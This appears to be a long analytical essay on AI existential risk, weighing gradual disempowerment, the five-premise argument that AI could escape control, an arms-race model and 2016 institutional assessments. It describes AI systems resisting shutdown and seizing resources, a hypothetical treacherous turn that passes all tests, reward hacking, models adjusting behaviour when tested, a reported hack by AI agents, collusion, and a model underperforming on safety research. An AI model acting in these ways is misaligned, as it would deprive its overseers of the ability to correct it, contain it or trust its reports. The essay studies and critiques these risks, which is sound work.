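Redistribution, the obvious remedy for poverty, could make the political problem worse, because citizens who live on government payments have less leverage than those whose taxes fund the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which high taxes and generous payments are among the reasons nobody revolts, and international limits on automation fail because any country that cheats gains a large advantage. A policy that prevented mass death could therefore make a loss of control easier to accept.

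Tom Davidson raises the most detailed objections in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, computers and land that produced the income, and governments could tax any income that AIs kept. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people, and does not see why those people would lose it too if their AI systems did what they wanted. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. He also thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

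*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers the similar defence that humans would keep the right to vote and could regulate and tax AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons in 2030 and eventually outnumber humans as voters. This would require governments to give robots the vote, which they could refuse to do.

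However, property and voting rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them, and a person whose labour has no value cannot rebuild lost savings by working. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but saw most of the new wealth go to other people.

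In a comment on Kulveit's online announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett notes that few people regard the decline of the aristocracy as bad, and asks whether a peaceful decline in human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. But aristocrats lost their power to other human beings, and their children could take part in the new economy. Whether a transfer of power to machines could be good depends partly on whether the machines' lives would have any value.

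Jedlička objects that the argument treats people as too passive. Kulveit's group describes many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself, but few in which alarm could lead voters, unions or governments to reverse it. Screenwriters in the United States had already used a strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Countries also differ, with stronger protections for workers in the European Union and tight state control of the economy in China. A worldwide and permanent loss of influence would have to overcome resistance in all of these places.

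In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers it unlikely that humans would survive such a transition for long, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write only that it could plausibly lead to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people have handed decisions to AI and lost every realistic way of taking them back.

Ordinary economic statistics might not reveal this, since output could grow throughout. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision.

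## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

Pamlin and Armstrong put AI on their 2015 list mainly because they thought people might lose control of it. They fitted the argument into a few paragraphs and left much of the reasoning to the works they cited, especially those of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and of Nick Bostrom, who expanded the same ideas in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument has five premises:

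1. People can build human-level AI.
2. Such an AI may improve itself quickly and become far more intelligent than people.
3. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and resist interference.
4. Its goals may leave out human survival.
5. People could not then contain it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of 0.63⁵ ≈ 10%, the top of the range that Pamlin and Armstrong published. At 90% each, the result would be 59%, and at 30% each, about 0.2%. Pamlin and Armstrong did not calculate their range this way, but the example shows how moderate disagreements about the premises can produce very large disagreements about the risk.

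### Premise 1: people can build human-level AI

Pamlin and Armstrong left open whether anyone would ever build human-level AI. Researchers had promised it before, and their failures had led to the "AI winter" of the late 1980s. The Cyc project began writing down human common sense by hand in 1984 and was still running almost thirty years later. By then many researchers had moved on to programs that learn from data, such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Some people took the earlier failures to mean that human-level AI must be far away. Pamlin and Armstrong cited a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that uncertainty about when it will arrive is no reason to assume it is far off.

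This premise needs much less defence now. According to *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed in a 2022 online debate that larger language models would still make mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Although Alexander chose examples that embarrass an opponent, they show real progress.

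In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed one of the people most alarmed by it. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. He estimated that, if development does not slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. His estimate concerns a much more powerful system than premise 1 requires.

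### Premise 2: it may improve itself quickly

A human-level AI would have some advantages over a person from the start. It would run faster on faster computers, work smoothly with other software, and exist in as many copies as its owners could afford to run. If it became good at computer research, it could also design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still. Pamlin and Armstrong thought this loop might produce an intelligence explosion.

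They also explained how it might fail. An AI might find a few easy improvements and then discover that the remaining ones are too hard even for its improved self. Suppose that its first round of changes adds 10 points to its ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points.

If each round instead adds 10% more than the one before, the gain is about 159 points after ten rounds and about 1,645 after thirty. The premise depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, and nobody in 2015 had the data to settle that.

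Past some point, more intelligence might also stop bringing more power. Pamlin and Armstrong doubted that anyone, however persuasive, could get 99% of Britain to vote for one party. Scientific ability might be limited too, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time.

Pinker made a similar point about experiments in 2026. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that each generation of models has been better than the last across many skills, and that nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just below human level. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will not surpass people, but it does not show how fast AI would learn things that require experiments. Proving a theorem requires no experiments,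 while AI research is in between, since its experiments run on computers and can be quick, but the larger ones are expensive.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a report on the acceleration of AI research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as one of the three big stories of its week. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR reported, AI progress had doubled. Premise 2 predicts faster progress, but a single doubling could come early in either of the patterns above. Slower revenue growth may mean that ability is not turning into economic power as quickly, or only that companies take time to adopt new tools.

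Training is another uncertainty, because models improve most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much research can't be checked this way. In August 2026, Patel and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, discussed whether AI research is checkable enough for the loop to start.

People can therefore agree about where AI is heading and still disagree about premise 2. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the belief in imminent superintelligence into claims about direction and claims about speed and scale. A sceptic could accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI, but doubt that it will do nearly all of it within a few years.

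### Premise 3: almost any goal would lead it to seek resources

This premise comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who used the word "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless its designers deliberately counteract it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games:

- A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself.
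- If somebody gave it a different goal, it would win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
- It cannot play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.
- More energy and computing power would help it play better, and nothing in its goal tells it to care who loses them.

This argument does not require the robot to fear death or enjoy power. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, extends it to resources that belong to others, which a system would have reasons to obtain by trade, but also by theft or murder.

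Omohundro expected even badly organised systems to develop in this direction, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle and waste money on every trip. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom was less sure in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), because an agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them, and removing them takes effort.

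Bostrom's version of the premise is also more cautious in holding only that certain intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas most people have good reasons to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do it. He also described exceptions. For example, an AI might change its own goals to convince partners that it will keep a bargain.

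Pamlin and Armstrong went further than Bostrom, writing that an extremely intelligent AI would probably acquire "maximal resources for almost all initial AI motivations". Bostrom made his strongest claims about a system with no serious rivals. Even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, such a system might keep gathering resources to count the paperclips again and again, but a small drawback to gathering more would be enough to make it stop.

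The argument depends partly on how many AIs there are. If many systems of similar ability exist, each has to consider how the others would respond if it seized resources, and might do better by trading. Bostrom accepted that rivalry complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understood. Pamlin and Armstrong answered that separate AIs might merge by sharing code or negotiating a common goal. Even if they stayed separate, a balance of power among AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs had reasons to protect them.

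In late 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, so the objection has some force. But the risk of AIs working together against people's wishes is no longer only theoretical. Patel interviewed Greenblatt partly about recent incidents in which AIs colluded and deceived humans.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that programs have no goals of their own. But Omohundro's argument needs only a system that reliably chooses actions that bring about some result, and a chess program does that without wanting anything. The objection has more force against the step from chess to the wider world, because an ordinary chess program can only make moves on the board and so cannot stop people from unplugging it.

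In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the subtler problem that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Suppose that seizing a power station would raise a robot's chance of winning its next game from 99.99% to 99.991%. This promotes the goal in the sense of making success more probable, but it is unclear whether such a tiny gain would be reason enough to fight people for the power station.

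The clearest recent case of an AI going beyond what people wanted is the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which involved OpenAI's AI agents earlier in 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano discussed the hack in a November lecture. Patel discussed it at length with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, including the AI's motives and the dangers of treating a machine too much like a person. The motives matter for premise 3. An agent that breaks into a computer because doing so helps with its task is behaving roughly as Omohundro predicted. But the agent may instead have learned that breaking in tends to earn a high score, without having any general tendency to gather resources. The damage to the victim is the same either way, but only a general tendency would lead the agent to resist being switched off.

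### Premise 4: its goals may leave out human survival

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could be enormously skilled in this sense and use that skill only to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom used the thesis to argue against the common expectation that a superintelligence would be kind or at least reasonable, which comes from associating intelligence with wisdom.

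The thesis does not depend on any particular view of morality. Even if moral facts exist and everyone who fully understands them feels moved to act on them, a system could be an excellent planner without that understanding.

Pamlin and Armstrong expected an AI to build a world without people, or without anything that makes human life worthwhile, unless its goals covered the survival and value of humanity "in exhaustive detail". They argued that people would be in its way and made of matter it could use.

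Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that a machine clever enough to take over the world would hardly misunderstand what people had asked it to do. Defenders of the argument reply that the machine would understand the request but have no goal of complying with it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower form of Bostrom's thesis, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

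The reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. Companies choose designs that people want to use, so the mere possibility of a machine with bad goals is weak evidence that they will build one. To argue that bad goals are likely, Bostrom added that a machine with a simple goal would probably be technically easier to build than one with human values.

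That looks less convincing in 2026. Today's language models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, without anyone writing out human values in exhaustive detail, and they can usually explain quite well what a person would want and why. On this point Pinker was closer to the truth than Pamlin and Armstrong.

Developers train a model by scoring its work and adjusting it to score higher, but the most helpful work does not always get the highest score. A programmer who asks for working code and checks it with an automatic test may get code that passes the test and does nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano worries that training rewards high scores rather than actual help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

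In 2008, Omohundro described a simple case of an AI raising its score without doing what its designers wanted. If designers told a chess robot to make the number in its "games won" register as large as possible, it could increase the number without playing. Omohundro thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world. With current methods, designers cannot write that goal into the system directly, so they have to train it to score well and hope it learns the goal they intended.

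Premise 4 therefore remains in the argument, but in a changed form. The likely failure is now a machine with a goal that nobody chose and that looks like the right one during training, rather than a machine carelessly given a crude goal. Most reward hacking so far is a nuisance, and faking a test result is very different from ignoring human survival. The link between them depends on whether reward hacking spreads to more important situations as models become more capable.

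### Premise 5: people could not contain it

Because an intelligent system could respond to attempts to stop it, Pamlin and Armstrong thought that the risk from AI should be analyzed with game theory, the mathematics of opponents who react to each other, rather than the simpler theory used for most risks. They did not think that either the developers of an extremely intelligent AI or an international regulator could easily control it.

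Designers might defend against this by confining an AI to answering questions, or by giving it a goal that included having very little effect on the world. Partly friendly goals might also be enough in some circumstances. Omohundro was pessimistic about barriers, because a capable system would treat any barrier between itself and its goal as another problem to solve.

With most technologies, engineers can build a weak version, watch it fail and improve it, and Pinker expected AI to develop in the same way. Bostrom explained why testing might not work for AI. Suppose that an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. While people can still switch it off, it will calculate the most digits by cooperating with them. Once it expects to calculate more digits without people, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". Before that moment, a safe AI and a dangerous one waiting to act would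 both pass every test, so people could not use the tests to tell them apart.

Pamlin and Armstrong also reported a 2013 talk in Beijing by Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg agreed that the AI research of the time did not appear to lead directly to dangerous systems, but he wanted safety work to start immediately because it might require answers to hard philosophical questions and because AI's abilities might jump suddenly.

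Testing has since become harder in the way Bostrom feared, though in a milder form. In November 2026, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that people are testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes good test results less reassuring, though it does not show that the models are hiding a plan, since a model may adjust its behaviour in this way without having one.

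Christiano also described how an attempt to shut down a hostile AI might fail without a battle. The AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to intervene, the public might not be able to tell whether it was stopping a dangerous AI or abusing its own power.

He told Patel that no single current method had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves as they become more capable. This plan requires AIs to do safety research well and honestly. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, which counts against the plan whether the model lacked the skill or held back.

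Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and thought it would be considerably higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. In a lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he called the risk over three years of the fastest possible development "something like a coin flip". Dividing the 10% by his one-in-three chance of superintelligence does not give the share of superintelligences he expects to take over, because the one-in-three figure assumes that development does not slow down, while the 10% allows for some precautions.

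These numbers are judgements, like the older ones, and other well-informed people reject them. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and objects to scenarios such as *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Alexander, who helped write that forecast, has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. People still decide whether to run today's systems, so the strongest claim in premise 5, that nobody could contain a far more intelligent AI, remains a prediction.

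### The arms-race model

People are more likely to be able to correct mistakes if developers are willing to take the time. To show why developers might be unwilling, Pamlin and Armstrong cited *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a random level of ability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

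A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How a team feels about a rival's success depends on enmity, *e*. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice. Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, then:

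- its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*
- it wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

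With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. The table applies the formulas to three levels of knowledge, with *µ* = 1 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
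| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger falls in every case when there is less enmity between teams, and rises in every case in the table when there are more teams. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand relative to one another. A team that knows it is behind has a strong reason to drop precautions to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to drop its own.

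Pamlin and Armstrong summarised this by writing that information has a negative effect. That is right if the alternative is complete ignorance, but at an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when everybody knows every team's ability than when each team knows only its own. AI companies today publish test scores within days of releasing a model, so they are probably closer to full openness than to ignorance.

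The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that cutting corners can cause a disaster and that the first AI determines the outcome, and believers and sceptics disagree on both points. It explains how teams that all want to avoid a disaster could still make one likely, and it points to remedies such as merging teams or building trust between them.

Christiano's concern in 2026 includes theft, which the model leaves out. Spies might steal a dangerous system that a laboratory had delayed, leaving the laboratory to compete with its own work. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that they should stop "right now".

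### Whether extinction is likelier than a lesser disaster

Pamlin and Armstrong gave two reasons for thinking that extremely intelligent AI would make extinction "more likely than lesser impacts". An AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and would otherwise remain a useful part of society. And an AI able to make civilisation collapse could certainly kill the survivors.

The first reason assumes that the AI loses little by waiting. Suppose that it values a successful attack at 1, a failed attack at 0, and continued cooperation at some *v* in between. Attacking makes sense when the chance of success is greater than *v*. An AI that expects to do well by cooperating, with *v* = 0.9, will attack only if it is more than 90% sure of winning, so its attacks will usually succeed. But if its owners plan to replace it tomorrow, *v* might be 0.01. It would then have a reason to attack with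 a 2% chance of success, and 98% of such attacks would fail.

Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledged this possibility elsewhere in the chapter, where they noted that people might be able to contain an attack by AIs that had to strike before they were ready. A contained attack could still kill a great many people, but its impact would be smaller.

An AI could also misjudge its chances of defeating humanity. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1% chance of success. Nearly all of them judge this correctly and do nothing, but 20 overestimate their chances and attack. There is an 82% chance that all 20 fail. The AIs that most overestimate their chances are the most likely to attack, so failed attacks could be common even if most AIs were good judges.

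The second reason fails for an AI with uneven abilities. Suppose an AI could design a terrible disease but had no robots. If it killed most of humanity, nobody would run the power stations, and the AI would soon stop working while some people were still alive. An AI that planned well would foresee this and wait, but one that was brilliant at biology and poor at planning might not. The AI in the *AI 2027* passage that Pinker quotes releases its biological weapons only after covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

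An AI could cause harm without attacking anyone. A system that managed a country's electricity badly could cause many deaths by accident, whether or not it could win a war.

Pamlin and Armstrong's claim is therefore reasonable for the case they had in mind, a superintelligence that judges its position accurately and has no deadline, but not for AI in general. If abilities grow in steps, weaker and more error-prone systems will come first, and smaller disasters should come before large ones. The Hugging Face hack fits this pattern, because the agents acted against people's interests when they had no prospect of taking over the world. A section of Patel's interview with Cotra is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get".

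Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems make the important decisions and ordinary people, or even a president, could not stop them. He does not assume that this would lead to extinction. In the lecture that Wells quotes, he thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the change or soon afterwards, perhaps because the Earth became hard to live on. If people survived, he would still regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

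### If there is no intelligence explosion

Pamlin and Armstrong did not treat superintelligence as inevitable. They expected a world of many AIs to bring economic dislocation and AI-enabled warfare even without an intelligence explosion.

They thought military AI might have extra safeguards, which would make sense because a weapon that disobeys orders is useless to a general. But an arms race could lead to AIs that have harmful goals or are built with few precautions. These dangers do not depend on premises 2 to 5, since people could start the war and choose the targets themselves.

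One version of this future involves whole brain emulation, in which scientists scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Pamlin and Armstrong thought that such minds would have safer goals than other AIs, because they would start with human ones, and that they would be less likely to become extremely intelligent. They would also be more likely to be able to suffer, so a society that mistreated them could do great moral harm without endangering any ordinary human.

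The two futures are less separate than the chapter suggests. In 2026, competing companies have many AIs of different abilities, and AI is speeding up AI research, as it would in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. A single system could still become dominant if one company's AI-driven research ran faster than the others'. If none did, people would have to worry about how armies and governments use AI as well as what AI does without human permission.

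## AI in the World Economic Forum's survey and in government assessments

The fear of losing control of AI spread from a small group of researchers, many of whom worked together. Business leaders and governments assessed AI in the same years, but most looked only ten or twenty years ahead and counted much smaller harms as serious. They were mainly concerned with jobs, weapons and faulty decisions.

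### The Forum's survey of 2016

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) draws on a survey of leaders in business, government, universities and other organisations, together with members of a professional body for risk managers. The survey ran from 7 September to 15 October 2016 and received 989 responses, of which the Forum kept 745 after dropping those that were less than half complete. About 47% of the respondents worked in business, 11% in government and 9% in universities. Economics was named as an area of expertise by 36%, and technology by 16% (119 people). Most of the respondents were not experts on AI, although the World Economic Forum (2016) described them as "nearly 900 experts" when it announced the first results that November.

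The main part of the survey covered 30 global risks. An event qualified if it could cause significant harm to several countries or industries within ten years, so the list included asset bubbles, illicit trade and badly planned cities. AI shared an entry, "adverse consequences of technological advances", with geoengineering and synthetic biology. That entry did not rank in the top five for either likelihood or impact. Respondents rated weapons of mass destruction highest for impact.

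AI was much more prominent in a special module on 12 emerging technologies, which the Forum introduced that year. The 2015 edition had already treated emerging technology as one of its "risks in focus" and discussed ethical dilemmas in AI and biotechnology. In 2016 the Forum asked respondents how likely each technology was to bring significant benefits within ten years, and how likely to bring severe negative consequences. Respondents also chose the three technologies that most needed better governance, and the three that would most worsen each of five kinds of global risk.

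AI and robotics, which the Forum treated as one technology, came first for negative consequences and first for governance. Respondents also named them most often as a driver of economic, geopolitical and technological risks. The table combines the published rankings with the Forum's own summary, the World Economic Forum's *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?*

| Technology | Need for better governance | Negative consequences | Benefits |
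|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | 1st | Highest | Above average |
| Biotechnologies | 2nd | Above average | Above average |
| Energy capture, storage and transmission | 3rd | Below average | Above average, with the best balance of benefit over harm |
| Blockchain | 4th | Above average | Below average |
| Geoengineering | 5th | Fourth highest | Lowest |
| Linked sensors (the "internet of things") | 7th | Second highest | Below average |

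Respondents thought internet-connected sensors and household gadgets were more likely than biotechnology to have severe negative consequences, so they cannot have been ranking these technologies by how many people they might kill. The Forum explained the result by the chance that criminals would use such devices to steal identities and money. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people, but that is much less likely to happen in any given decade than such thefts.

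People can also want better governance for a technology without fearing it. Energy technology ranked third among the technologies needing better governance, although respondents saw more net benefit in it than in anything else on the list. The Forum had defined governance as rules and institutions that increase benefits as well as reduce harm, so someone who wanted faster approval of power lines could reasonably have voted for it. AI had very few rules, but biotechnology came second even though it already had many, including a US regulatory framework from 1986 and an international convention that 196 countries had ratified.

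### What a perception score measures

Respondents rated likelihood from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). The World Economic Forum attached a range of probabilities to each number so that everyone would read the scale the same way. In the main survey, for example, 1 meant less than 5% and 7 meant more than 95%. Across all 12 technologies, the average score was 5.6 for benefits, which the Forum equated with a probability of 55 to 75%, and 3.8 for negative consequences, which it equated with 25 to 45%.

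Even this conversion is doubtful. The published figures fit a scale on which 3 meant 25–45%, 4 meant 45–55%, 5 meant 55–75% and 6 meant 75–95%. If the Forum used that scale, it rounded both averages down, although 3.8 is much closer to 4 than to 3.

A larger problem is that the scores do not refer to a definite event. AI scored above the average of 3.8, but this does not show that the Forum's respondents saw at least a one-in-four chance of an AI disaster by 2026, because each respondent decided what "severe negative consequences" meant. One may have pictured unemployed lorry drivers, another a war between robots. The ten years ended in the autumn of 2026, and nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, because people could disagree about whether the predicted thing had happened. A forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by a given date does not have this problem.

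The scale was also too coarse for rare catastrophes. In the 2015 report, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of an infinite impact at 0.1% or less for every risk they quantified except AI. On a scale like the Forum's, those estimates would all count as a 1, and so would a probability of 4%. A person who thought AI had a 3% chance of ending civilisation within ten years would have had to choose "extremely unlikely".

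Averages also hide disagreement. Ten people who all choose 4, agreeing that the odds are about even, have the same average as a sharply divided group in which five choose 1 and five choose 7.

In the governance results, more than 40% of respondents included AI among their three choices, and more than 40% included biotechnology. If respondents had chosen three of the twelve technologies at random, each technology would have been chosen by about 25% of them. Respondents therefore favored AI more than chance would predict, but not overwhelmingly.

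A perception score measures how much a technology worries a particular group of people. The score is useful when the group includes executives and officials who decide how to spend money. It is weaker evidence about the technology itself, especially since the Forum found that news coverage of whether to fear AI rose steadily from 2013 to 2016, and some respondents may have been repeating what they had read.

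### The Forum's reasons and Oxford's

The Forum described AI and robotics as machines that can substitute for human beings in tasks involving thought, multitasking and fine motor skills. That description leads readers to think of jobs first. In its summary, the Forum accordingly asked what would happen to hospitality workers if robot chefs became common, and whether a self-driving car should hit a pedestrian or a wall.

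In the report's chapter on AI, Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck, who both worked for the Forum, wrote that AI was already affecting employment and inequality, and that programs could pick up prejudices from their training data. They were also concerned that people would come to depend on decisions that nobody fully understood. They cited the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, in which share prices fell suddenly and then recovered, as cases of narrow AI having effects that nobody had planned.

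Some experts wanted to run powerful AI in a "sandbox", a space cut off from other systems. Davis and Philbeck pointed out that useful programs often need outside connections, as the legal assistant ROSS needed access to online databases. Omohundro had expected a capable AI to find its own way around barriers, while Davis and Philbeck argued that users would remove them for convenience. Developers have since routinely given AI agents internet access.

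Weapons got more space than in Pamlin and Armstrong's discussion. In a separate box, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy drew a lesson from AlphaGo, which tried to maximise its chance of winning and did not care by how much it won. Suppose that an autonomous weapon had the same kind of goal and could choose between two attacks:

- The first kills 10 people and has a 95% chance of success.
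- The second kills 1,000 people and has a 95.1% chance of success.

It would choose the second attack, although the laws of war require force to be proportionate. A designer could penalize the weapon for each death, but would then have to decide how large to make the penalty and whether it covered everything else that mattered. Rickli also expected such weapons to attack in swarms that overwhelm defences. That would give an advantage to whichever side struck first, and he thought it might already be too late to prevent an arms race.

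Davis and Philbeck were cautious about superintelligence in the chapter. They reported that "some serious thinkers" saw a possible existential threat, and that predictions for human-level AI ranged from the 2030s to never. They considered it prudent, and perhaps morally obligatory, to think about the danger, but concluded that superintelligent systems were "for now, only a theoretical threat". Their notes on these passages cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Armstrong. The Forum's chapter therefore brought Oxford's argument to a wider audience and should not count as independent support for it.

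In another box, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the fullest account of the danger. He compared it to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. People may leave something out when they give a machine an objective, and the machine may then achieve it in a way they would hate. A superintelligent machine would probably also have taken steps to prevent people from switching it off.

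Russell's proposed remedy was a machine that is uncertain of its objective. It would try to achieve what people really want, and learn what that is by watching them. This design could make it accept being switched off. In a hypothetical example, a household robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

- If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.
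- If it leaves the switch alone, and she stops it whenever the plan is bad, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, though it would gain nothing from this if it were certain its plan was good. The example assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one. Russell acknowledged that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes it hard to learn their values from their behaviour.

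Most of the Forum's reasons for concern apply even without an intelligence explosion or human-level AI. They involve harm within ten years, much of which people could repair. Pamlin and Armstrong put AI on their list because they thought the worst outcome would be permanent. The two sets of reasons overlap in that Rickli's weapon and Russell's Midas machine both pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about. The two machines differ in how capable they are and how much damage they could do before anybody stopped them.

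### The White House report of 2016

Two official reports on AI are dated 12 October 2016. One is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The White House prepared the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses.

The US National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology described an intelligence explosion that would produce superintelligence, and a "dystopian vision" in which people would at best lose control of their future and at worst become extinct. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

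The committee gave two main reasons. First, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The committee also pointed to a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Second, the committee doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow, since machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level.

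The other reason was that the committee thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the government should address current problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. The Future of Humanity Institute had reasoned similarly in 2014, when it proposed measures that would be useful whichever danger came first.

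This works for some policies, such as training specialists and funding safety research, which a government should do in either case. It works less well for measures that are essential if the fears are right but costly otherwise, such as limits on the most powerful systems or a treaty to enforce them. Whether these can wait depends on the timing. Suppose a treaty takes 15 years to negotiate. If human-level AI is 40 years away, governments can wait 25 years to start. If it is 14 years away, a treaty would come a year too late even if they started now.

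"At least decades" was a fair summary of what most experts considered likely, but it left out the smaller chance of an early arrival, which matters most when the possible harm is very large. The committee's footnote gave the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was 14 years away. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer from the most-cited researchers had been a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024.

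Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, but the committee's description of progress toward general AI is already out of date in 2026. The committee saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and wrote that decades of attempts to cross it had made little headway.

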